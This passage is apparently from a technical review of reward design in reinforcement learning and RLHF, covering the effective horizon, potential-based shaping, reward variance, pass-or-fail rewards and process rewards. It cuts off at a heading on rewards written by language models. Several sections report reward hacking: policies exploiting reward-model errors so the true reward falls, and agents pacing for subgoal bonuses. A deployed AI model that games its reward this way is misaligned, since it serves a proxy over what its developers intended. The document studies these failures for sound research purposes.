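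It would be more informative to repeat the experiment with the potential set to zero whenever an episode ends, including at timeouts. The effective horizon would then predict no change for any potential, so it couldn't explain any consistent change in how fast PPO or DQN learned. Wiewiora's result gives a reason to expect such changes, because a potential acts on a Q-learner's initial value estimates, and GORP doesn't start with any.

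### Does delay slow learning?

The effective horizon and the reward horizon also respond differently to delayed rewards. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every correct action until its first mistake and nothing after that, so it can find the right action by looking one step ahead. Now suppose the agent receives the same total all at once at the end of the episode. GORP still compares the same totals, so the effective horizon doesn't change. The reward horizon grows to the full length of the episode, because no shorter window contains any reward.

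Laud and DeJong would expect learning to be slower now, as it was in their walking-robot test. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated their result and didn't train agents on a delayed version of a task.

Their argument is sound for GORP, but GORP has an advantage over PPO. It keeps all earlier actions fixed while it tests an action, so a final reward for those earlier actions adds the same amount to every total. PPO's earlier actions vary between episodes, so a single reward at the end mixes their effects with those of the action PPO is evaluating. DQN passes information about a late reward back one step at a time, and Park and colleagues' results on long chains suggest that this slows learning.

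The effective horizon predicts the ranking of the 155 tasks better than the planning window, which ignores distant rewards. But the tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of delayed rewards.

An experiment could distinguish between the two views by using several copies of each task that differ only in when the agent receives its rewards. One copy would give rewards immediately, others every 5 or 20 steps, and the last at the end of the episode. Each delayed reward would have to be the full sum of the rewards held back, not the average that Laud and DeJong used. The agent would also need to observe the sum held back so far, since the next reward would otherwise depend on events that the current state doesn't record. Without discounting, each policy would receive the same total reward in every copy, and the effective horizon would also be the same. If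 PPO and DQN still learned more slowly as the delay grew, the reward horizon would be the better predictor of how fast these algorithms learn. Adding a learner that uses only complete returns, such as REINFORCE, would help show how much of the slowdown came from learning from estimates.

### When actions have random results

GORP works only in deterministic tasks, because it has to return to the same state by repeating the same actions. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). SQIRL also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the total reward that follows each state and action. It then improves these predictions with k − 1 rounds of updates, each of which looks one step further ahead, and chooses the action with the highest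 predicted reward.

They also redefined the effective horizon so that it no longer refers to a particular algorithm. With the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is the smallest value over all depths k of

k + log_A(1 / gap²),

where the gap is the smallest difference, in any state and at any step, between the best and second-best actions after k − 1 rounds of exact updates to the random policy's Q-values. Only depths at which acting greedily is optimal count. With four actions, halving the gap raises the effective horizon by exactly 1.

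Laidlaw and colleagues made the 155 tasks random by adding a 25 per cent chance at each step that the environment would repeat the previous action. In more than half of these versions, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values earned a return at least 95 per cent of the way from the lowest possible to the highest. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. The earlier findings therefore don't depend on perfectly predictable environments. Unlike GORP, SQIRL uses a network that can apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

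However, the extension doesn't help a designer choose between potentials, because shaping doesn't change this gap at any depth if the potential is zero at the end of every episode.

### The scale and offset of a potential

Deep learning agents can nevertheless be very sensitive to the choice of potential, even between two that order the states identically. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains this by looking at a Q-learner's first updates. Suppose that every Q-value starts at Q₀. The first update raises the estimate for an action only if

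shaped reward > (1 − γ)Q₀.

For shaping to guide exploration from the start, moves to better states should earn more than this threshold, and other moves should earn less.

This requirement limits the scale of the potential. With a reward of 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere and a Q-table that starts at zero, potentials have to lie between 0 and 1. If a designer multiplies the corridor's helpful potential by ten, cells 3 and 4 have potentials of 9 and 10. Entering the goal from cell 4 then gives an immediate reward of 1 − 10 = −9, while stepping back to cell 3 gives only −1.9. The agent first learns to avoid the goal, although going there is still optimal in the long run.

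A designer can also change the *offset*. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to the reward for every move between such states. If an ordinary step has a reward of r and the Q-values start at Q₀, choosing b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r cancels the effects of r and Q₀. Müller and Kudenko tested this with tabular Q-learning in a grid world with a reward at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95. When they started the Q-values at −1, 0 or 1, the agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the matching shift of −0.05, 0 or 0.05, respectively.

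The correction worked less reliably with a penalty of 1 per step. It required a shift of 1, which lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by 20. Ending an episode then gives the agent a bonus of about 20, because the potential returns to zero. To keep the reward faithful, the potential must also be zero after a timeout, so the agent gets the same bonus when time runs out. Some runs found the goal very quickly, but the timeout bonus slowed learning in others, which kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

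Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for small improvements. When the potential is positive, this happens for any move that raises it by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ, or about 0.005 at a discount factor of 0.99 and a potential of 0.5. Müller and Kudenko therefore made the potential grow exponentially. With the right offset, the sign of the shaping reward then depends only on the size of the improvement.

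They tested different shifts with DQN on two control tasks, averaging over ten training runs. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and the potential was higher when the pole was more upright. With a shift of zero or less, the agent learned faster and found better policies than without shaping. With positive shifts, performance stayed close to zero. A likely reason is the bonus for ending an episode. At a discount factor of 0.99, a shift of 1 gives the agent an immediate reward of about 100 for dropping the pole.

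In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, with a penalty of 1 for each step. The potential was the car's speed. DQN solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1. A shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies, as the theory predicts. All the shifts tested leave the effective horizon unchanged if the potential is zero at every ending, yet DQN's success depended on the shift.

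The Mountain Car result appears to contradict Sun and colleagues' finding that a negative shift helped DQN in a similar hill-climbing task. But their agents had no potential to guide them, so optimism about untried actions was useful. When a potential already guides the agent towards good states, the same optimism can lead the agent to spend time on actions the potential would have discouraged.

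## Does the best reward depend on the learner? Evidence from language models

In small grids, agents learned faster when a teacher adapted the reward to their current policy. Language models allow a larger test of this idea, because developers can train many different models on the same task and choose among many reward functions for it.

### Accuracy and reward variance

A language model is a policy that takes a prompt and writes an output, one word or word fragment at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which output people prefer. The developers then sample a few outputs for each prompt, score them with the reward model, and use policy gradient to make outputs with above-average scores more likely. Most developers also add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's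 output probabilities move away from their starting values. Each output gets a single score, so we can treat it as a single action, and discounting has no effect.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *accuracy*, the proportion of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that learning speed also depends on *reward variance*. For one prompt, this is

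Var = E[ (r(y) − r̄)² ],

where y is an output drawn from the current policy and r̄ is the average reward. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn outputs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are and on how often the policy produces each output.

### A flat landscape with two outputs

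Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, and the learner, like the one in Devidze and colleagues' formula, picks each with probability proportional to exp(θ). If p is the probability of the better output and d is the difference between the two rewards, then

slope = p(1 − p)d

reward variance = p(1 − p)d².

The slope is the rate at which the expected reward rises with the better output's θ. It is at most half the square root of the reward variance. The last column below shows the time, in arbitrary units, that the learner takes to reach a 90 per cent chance of choosing the better output if each θ changes continuously at a rate equal to its own slope.

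| Rewards | Starting p | Reward variance | Slope | Time to p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 332 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 61 |

The reward is perfectly accurate in every row. Learning is slow in the second row because the reward barely separates the outputs, and in the third because the policy rarely produces the better one.

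If the learner knew the exact slope, multiplying the rewards in the second row by 50 would let it learn as fast as with those in the first. In practice, the learner has to estimate the slope from a few sampled outputs. Razin and colleagues warn that larger rewards also amplify the noise in that estimate. In their preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards didn't change the trends.

### Three theorems about speed

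Razin and colleagues' first theorem covers any language model that writes its output piece by piece. It gives a minimum time for the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a chosen amount, and this minimum is proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts, using the starting policy. The result holds for the true reward as well as the one used in training. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the slope is small and changes slowly, so the policy can't quickly reach a region where the slope is steeper. The bound is too loose to predict actual training times. It shrinks with the square of the maximum output length, and a thousandfold drop in variance raises it only tenfold.

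The other two theorems assume a simpler policy that stores a separate number for every output. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount, and an almost completely inaccurate one that does so much faster. The accurate model gives nearly equal rewards to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The inaccurate model puts one good output far above the others and ranks the others backwards, so with 100 possible outputs its accuracy is at most 2 per cent. Training with the inaccurate model takes longer in inverse proportion to the starting probability of the good output, so it is fast only if the policy already produces that output reasonably often.

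At almost any level of accuracy, a language model learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others, so accuracy isn't itself a disadvantage. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N outputs and a reward model picks one. Only the ranking matters here, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small the differences between its scores.

The third theorem implies that no single ranking of reward models by learning speed is right for every learner. Suppose A and B are both good outputs. One reward model gives 1 to A and −1 to everything else, and another gives 1 to B and −1 to everything else. A policy that often produces A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. A policy that often produces B but almost never A does better with the second, even if both policies start with the same expected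 true reward.

### The same ranking with less separation

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained five new reward models on comparisons labeled by ArmoRM, varying how many used Pythia's own outputs instead of outputs from an existing dataset. They also made another reward by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. For those prompts, this shrinks the differences between the outputs' rewards without changing their ranking.

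| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of prompts with Pythia's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate learned rewards. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall as the policy exploited errors in the reward model (*reward hacking*).

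After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in the training reward and 0.834 with the gain in the true reward. The corresponding correlations for accuracy on Pythia's outputs were −0.762 and −0.283. The average of reward variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain in the true reward, with a correlation of 0.940.

These variances are comparable only because Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on one scale. Otherwise, multiplying a reward by ten would multiply its variance by a hundred. They sampled ten outputs for each of 500 prompts, then subtracted each reward function's mean over all 5,000 outputs and divided by its standard deviation. Each reward's total variance is therefore 1, which includes differences between prompts and between outputs for the same prompt. Only differences within a prompt can teach the model which output to prefer. These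 account for about a quarter of the total variance for the true reward and nearly two thirds for the highest-variance learned reward. A likely reason is that the learned reward models were trained only on comparisons within prompts, which carry no information about differences between prompts.

The common scale also makes the correlation of 0.982 less impressive. If a reward function's differences within prompts are larger, the same change in the policy raises that reward more, so some correlation is automatic. The gain in the true reward is a better test, but its correlation of 0.834 comes from only six reward functions. In four reruns with a 1-billion-parameter model, this correlation was 0.26–0.41. Averaging variance with accuracy raised it to 0.73–0.89 in three of the reruns but only to 0.29 in the fourth.

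Compression may have changed the best possible policy as well as the speed of learning. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best possible policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The experiment used λ = 0.05, so a reward difference of 1 changes the odds between two outputs by a factor of almost 500 million. After compression, the same difference changes the odds by only about 2 per cent, so on half of the prompts the best policy under the compressed reward is nearly the same as the starting policy. However, Razin and colleagues report that varying λ had no noticeable effect on the trends, and their lower bound on training time holds with or without the penalty.

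### Matching reward models to language models

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. The table shows the average gain in the true reward over three runs for three of the language models.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
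| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model performed best for each language model, although the top two for Pythia-1B were too close to rank. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three and produced the largest gains in its own reward. It was also the least accurate on the models' outputs, so those gains carried over poorly to the true reward. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions, all four gains were between 0.091 and 0.099, too close to show which reward model was best.

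The results also depended on the training algorithm. Most experiments used RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt. When Razin and colleagues switched to GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its clear lead on Llama-3.2-1B.

### Raising the variance on purpose

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of outputs for a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore produce the same update as rewards of 1 and 0. Apart from the KL penalty, multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 0.001 should make hardly any difference. The compressed reward would probably be at much less of a disadvantage under GRPO, but Razin and colleagues tested it only with RLOO.

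Dividing by the standard deviation can also do harm. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that common reward models for images give almost the same score to every image generated from one prompt. Dividing by such a small spread magnifies trivial differences. The image generator's scores then keep rising while the real quality of its images gets worse.

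In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead choose new rewards that maximise the variance while keeping the mean, the permitted range and the order of the outputs. They prove that the solution needs at most three different values: the top of the range, the bottom, and one in between. Suppose four equally likely outputs have rewards of 0.6, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the variance rises from 0.006 to 0.25. The method can create ties, as it does here between the best and second-best outputs. After GRPO's rescaling the change is smaller, from 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 to 1, 1, −1 and −1. Yang and colleagues report significantly more efficient training than with ordinary GRPO.

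*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to pass-or-fail rewards and reports faster convergence. Razin and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain this result, because noise that averages to zero leaves each output's expected reward unchanged and so adds no information about which output is better. *p1* (2026) studies a related task, the search for a good system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model). It found that differences in average reward between system prompts made it easier to find a better one, while differences in reward between responses to the same prompt made it harder.

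### Pass-or-fail rewards

In tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the reward is often 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when the model always or never succeeds. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the learning signal that is proportional to this variance, and *MMR1* (2025) proves a similar result for the expected improvement from REINFORCE.

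Under GRPO, a group whose outputs all get the same reward provides no learning signal. If each output is correct with probability p, this happens to a group of eight 0.8 per cent of the time at p = 0.5, 43 per cent at p = 0.1 and 92 per cent at p = 0.01. Developers therefore often discard these prompts and sample others until the batch is full, which adapts the choice of problems to the learner without changing the reward function. As *ReNCE* (2026) explains, a prompt that is too hard at first can return once the model sometimes solves it. *RLPR* (2025) extends the practice to graded rewards by dropping prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation.

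Reward variance is highest on prompts the model solves half the time, but somewhat harder prompts often worked better in experiments. *ReNCE* got better results by keeping only prompts with at least 50 per cent wrong answers than by removing only those with no variance. *S²R* (2025) found that training was most stable on prompts with success rates between 10 and 70 per cent. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three ranges on tasks graded against written criteria.

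| Success rate of the starting model | Training examples | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The 40 to 60 per cent range, where variance is highest, gave the best result on only one of the three tests. One possible reason is that variance does not measure how much the model still has to learn. Prompts with success rates of 30 and 70 per cent have the same variance, 0.21, but the model has more room to improve on the harder one. The 10–30 per cent range had less than half as many examples as the others, which may partly explain its weaker results.

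### Partial credit and mediocre outputs

Another way to avoid zero variance is to reward parts of an answer. *SEVA* (2026) adds up separate scores for the format, evidence and conclusions of a fact-checking model, so the total can vary even when every conclusion in a group is wrong. But the starting model made format errors 28 per cent of the time, so some of what it learns early on is about format instead of fact-checking.

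Partial credit can also slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre output that it already produces more often than the best one. A reward function that wrongly scores the mediocre output low can then lead to faster learning than the true reward.

Suppose a prompt has a best, a mediocre and a bad output, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.3 and 0.69. The average reward is −0.44, so the best and mediocre outputs are both above average. Each output's θ changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre output and only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best one. The mediocre output soon has most of the probability, and the best one needs roughly 10,000 units of time to reach a probability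 of 0.9. If the mediocre output's reward is changed to −1, the best output reaches 0.9 in about 40 units.

The change lowers the reward variance from 0.70 to 0.04, yet here the policy finds the best output far sooner with the altered reward. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' theorem, which gives only a minimum training time. Which reward is faster also depends on how progress is measured. The policy reaches an average true reward of 0.6 within about five units when trained with the true reward, much sooner than with the altered one.

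Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward function gave 0.5 for each constraint the model satisfied, and the other gave 1 only when it satisfied both. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed. They also cite other research in which a model almost never produced a fully correct answer at first, and starting with partial credit before switching to the stricter reward worked better than using the stricter reward throughout.

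They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and looked for a version of accuracy that would predict the gain in the true reward. The best version ignored ranking errors when the reward model scored the worse outputs below the policy's current average, since training rarely makes such outputs more likely. Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a higher score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, doesn't always produce a better language model. Its smallest reward model (7 billion parameters) tended to encourage longer outputs.

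### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) adds a reward for each step to the reward for the final answer in multi-step mathematical problems. The step reward measures *progress*, which is how much the step changes the probability that another policy, the *prover*, would reach the correct answer if it took over. This change is the step's advantage under the prover's policy.

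The best prover depends on the model being trained. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step and a very weak one almost never succeeds, so both give rewards close to zero. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of success after a good step and a 10 per cent chance after a bad one. If the prover is the same model with four attempts, its chances are 59 and 34 per cent, so the difference grows from 10 to 25 percentage points. With 32 attempts, its chances are 99.9 and 96.6 per cent, a difference of only about 3 points. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the model's improvement that rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the model is likely to take. The bound falls when the steps that help the prover differ greatly from those that help the model.

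They trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 per cent over training with outcome rewards alone, and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so a weaker model can help teach a stronger one. The efficiency figure covers only the reinforcement learning runs, not the extra solutions needed to train the network that predicts progress.

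Progress is closely related to potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. Over a complete solution, the progress rewards add up to the final result minus the prover's initial chance of success. If the learner credited each step with all the progress that followed, the expected update would point in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress, which gives the learner new information but loses shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. When they rewarded steps for a strong prover's chance of success, rather than for the change in that chance, the model learned only to rephrase the question.

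Later methods measure progress in other ways. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the model's confidence and correctness partway through a solution, without training a reward model, and reports higher accuracy and much shorter answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model to score progress and reports better sample efficiency than with sparse rewards. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) changes what it rewards as the learner improves. It rewards solved sub-questions on problems the model rarely gets right, then rewards useful and well-organised steps in correct solutions. This improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy over outcome-only GRPO.

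*VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step scores can be biased and open to reward hacking, so it ties them to a check of the final answer. Measuring progress by repeated attempts is also hard outside language models. A language model can restart from any point in a solution, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that researchers can't reset a robot to the same state at will.

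## Can a reward be fast and faithful if the designer does not already know the answer?

Many of the fastest rewards described so far require the designer to know the optimal value function or the target policy in advance. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) point out that using the optimal value function as a potential is circular for a single task, because the designer must know the solution before helping the agent find it.

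Most designers know less than that, but they do know something, such as roughly which states are good, what some of the subgoals are, or how to describe the task in words.

### Using a rough guess to explore less

An agent that knows nothing about its task may have to visit every state at least once. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked how much of this exploration a rough guess at the optimal value function can save. They call the guess Ṽ and assume that

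V\*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s)

in every state, for some number β of at least 1. The guess can therefore be too low by a factor of up to β, and it can be too high by any amount.

Gupta and colleagues use the guess, Ṽ, inside the learning algorithm rather than as a reward. They modify UCBVI, a standard algorithm that builds a model of the environment and plans with an exploration bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Their version makes the bonus depend on Ṽ instead of the length of the episode, and caps the estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

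The cap reduces how much the agent has to explore. Suppose an agent is at a fork where the right-hand path is worth 0.8 and the left-hand path leads to a state with a guessed value of 0.4. If β is 1.5, the cap on that state's value is 0.6. The agent's optimistic estimate for the right-hand path stays at 0.8 or above, so after a few tries it stops going left and never explores the rest of that path. If β is 2.5, the cap is 1, and the agent has to explore both paths.

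Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret after T episodes of H steps is at most of the order of

H · βṼ_max · √(S′AT),

apart from logarithms and a second term that grows only logarithmically with T. Here Ṽ_max is the largest guessed value, A is the number of actions and S′ is the number of states that the guess can't rule out. The standard bound they compare this with has H² in place of H · βṼ_max and counts all the states. For a given average regret, the number of episodes in the leading term is proportional to S′, so ruling out half the states halves it. The second term can be large if the caps exclude wrong actions only narrowly.

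The smaller bonus requires much less knowledge than the cap does. If no episode can earn more than 1, a designer can set Ṽ to 1 everywhere and β to 1. This satisfies the assumption and replaces H² with H, although it rules out no states and gives no information about where the goal is.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method in three small mazes by measuring regret, which reflects learning speed under the original reward. The agent with both changes did best, usually followed by the agent with only the cap. The gains were large in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and one half was irrelevant, and smaller in a corridor where all exploration led towards the goal. However, they made the guesses by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the experiments show how much a guess of a given quality helps, but not how a designer could get one. The designer doesn't have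 to know β, because a selection algorithm that tried several values during training did about as well unless the guess was poor.

Since the reward never changes and the bonuses fade, the agent still learns the intended behaviour if the assumption holds. If the guess is too low, the cap can permanently keep the agent from choosing the best path. At the fork, a cap of 0.6 on the path worth 0.8 would make the agent prefer an alternative worth 0.7, and more experience wouldn't correct this. A guess that is too high only slows learning. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes a similar condition for shaping the reward of R-max, where the learner stays optimistic if the potential is never lower than the true value.

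### Potentials learned during training

A designer without even a rough guess of the state values can use the agent's own estimates. Adamczyk and colleagues multiply the agent's current estimate of each state's value by a constant η and use the result as the potential. The potential improves as the estimates improve. If training converges, it approaches η/(1 + η) times the optimal value function, or two thirds of it when η is 2.

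In the five-cell corridor, starting from a table of zeros, this potential is zero everywhere until the agent first reaches the goal, so it doesn't help the agent get there. After that, it spreads information about the goal faster. With a learning rate of 0.5 and η = 2, the first success raises the entry for stepping right in cell 4 to 0.5, as before. The next straight trip raises the entry for cell 3 to 0.675 instead of 0.225. But this overshoots the entry's correct value under the final shaped reward, which is only 0.3.

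Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence only for η below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 at a discount factor γ of 0.99. Their experiments on 40 Atari games used the same γ but set η between 0.5 and 10, so the proof doesn't cover them. They trained DQN for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting, and picked the best η for each game. Scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and fell in six. The median score rose from about 45 to 60 per cent of human level. The learning curves showed faster early progress and better performance later.

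Choosing the best of six values after only five runs each probably exaggerates these gains. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for a simple method that learns only state values, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same number. DQN is more complicated, but they used the same learning rate for every η, so larger updates may also explain some of the improvement. In a small grid, the method reduced the number of steps to convergence by about 20 per cent, but these steps were calculations with a known model, not interactions with the environment.

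A potential can also come from a person's advice. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that lets an adviser reward any action and learns a potential whose shaping terms reproduce that advice. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method can change the optimal policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues had believed that starting the potential at zero would prevent this, but the learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it doesn't cancel when the agent compares actions. Once the potential has settled, the agent is in effect training on the original reward plus the advice, and misleading advice can leave it with the wrong policy.

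Behboudian and colleagues found a correction that restored the optimal policy, but with it, good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and instead biases the agent's choices towards the advice, gradually reducing that bias to zero. In their experiments, the agent learned faster with good advice and still reached the optimal policy with misleading advice.

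### How a faster reward stops being faithful

Designers often reward subgoals directly, without turning them into a potential. Suppose the corridor agent gets a bonus b every time it enters cell 3, the halfway point. In cell 4, finishing is worth 1. If the agent instead steps back to cell 3 and keeps pacing between the two cells, it earns

b + 0.81b + 0.81²b + … = b/0.19.

Pacing is therefore better once b exceeds 0.19, less than a fifth of the reward for finishing. In general, the threshold is 1 − γ², where γ is the discount factor, so it falls to about 0.02 when γ is 0.99. A smaller b is enough to distract an agent that plans further ahead, because the agent gives more weight to later laps.

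Course slides from Brown University describe the same problem with a soccer robot rewarded for reaching the ball. The total reward for reaching it can exceed the reward for scoring.

A potential of b in cell 3 removes the incentive to pace, because the agent gets 0.9b for entering the cell but loses b when it leaves in either direction. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Gupta and colleagues similarly converted exploration bonuses into potential-based form. In two small grid tasks, this prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

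Potential-based shaping is still unsafe if the designer forgets to set the potential to zero when an episode ends. In an example from Grześ, an episode can end in two ways. One ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential zero, the final step gives a shaped reward of 100 + 10γ for the first ending and 1,000γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

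Only the final state of an episode needs a potential of zero, and the same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode. Grześ shows that leaving out the shaping term on the last step instead only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the second-to-last state then stays in the total.

Restricting the form of the reward can also make speed and faithfulness conflict. In 2021, Devidze and colleagues limited how many states have rewards. Such a limit makes the reward less informative, but a faithful reward is still possible because the designer can always keep the original reward at the goal.

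Other restrictions can rule out every faithful reward. Suppose a robot carries parcels along a corridor and must go right when loaded and left when empty, forever. A designer who can set only one number for "right" and one for "left" can't express this task. The robot will do best by always going in the direction with the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal. The designer would have to let the reward depend on whether the robot is loaded.

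### What experienced designers do

In practice, most people design a reward by trying one, watching the agent and adjusting it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92 per cent of 24 surveyed practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. The paper then studies the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

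Booth and colleagues first trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 rewards of this form and ranked the rewards by the agents' total task score over all of training. This score combines learning speed with final performance. Changing the discount factor produced an almost unrelated ranking, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward gave an average total score of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, but 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

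That comparison may reflect more than a change in learning speed, because Booth and colleagues had removed only the most obviously wrong rewards, and changing the discount factor can change which policy an unfaithful reward makes optimal. Changing the learning rate can't change the optimal policy, yet the correlation between results at the two learning rates they tested was still only 0.11. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that were correct for at least the easier layouts, and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. This is good evidence that a reward tuned for one learner may be a poor choice for another, at least in this environment.

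Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. To test faithfulness separately from learning, they calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its task score with the best possible score. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were correct, but only 47 per cent were also correct when food and water were in opposite corners.

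A common cause was that people rated how good each state was without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ratings look sensible. Staying there guarantees the agent 0.3 per step. On the longest route in that grid, which takes nine steps, it has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again.

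Such ratings would be safer if the agent looked only one step ahead, or if the ratings matched the optimal advantages, which are never positive. In this study, 83 per cent of participants gave states such ratings, while 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all of the participants added extra rewards, even though every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward for not being hungry.

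To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on every reward each participant had tried. For 15 of the 22 participants included, at least one discarded reward scored much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One person discarded a reward that averaged about 138,000 with a version of DQN and submitted one that averaged about 1,000. Testing about four rewards per person with three algorithms gave several chances to find such a case. The test also ignored which algorithm each participant had chosen, so it shows that the submitted rewards transferred poorly, but not that they were bad for their original purpose.

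### Rewards written by language models

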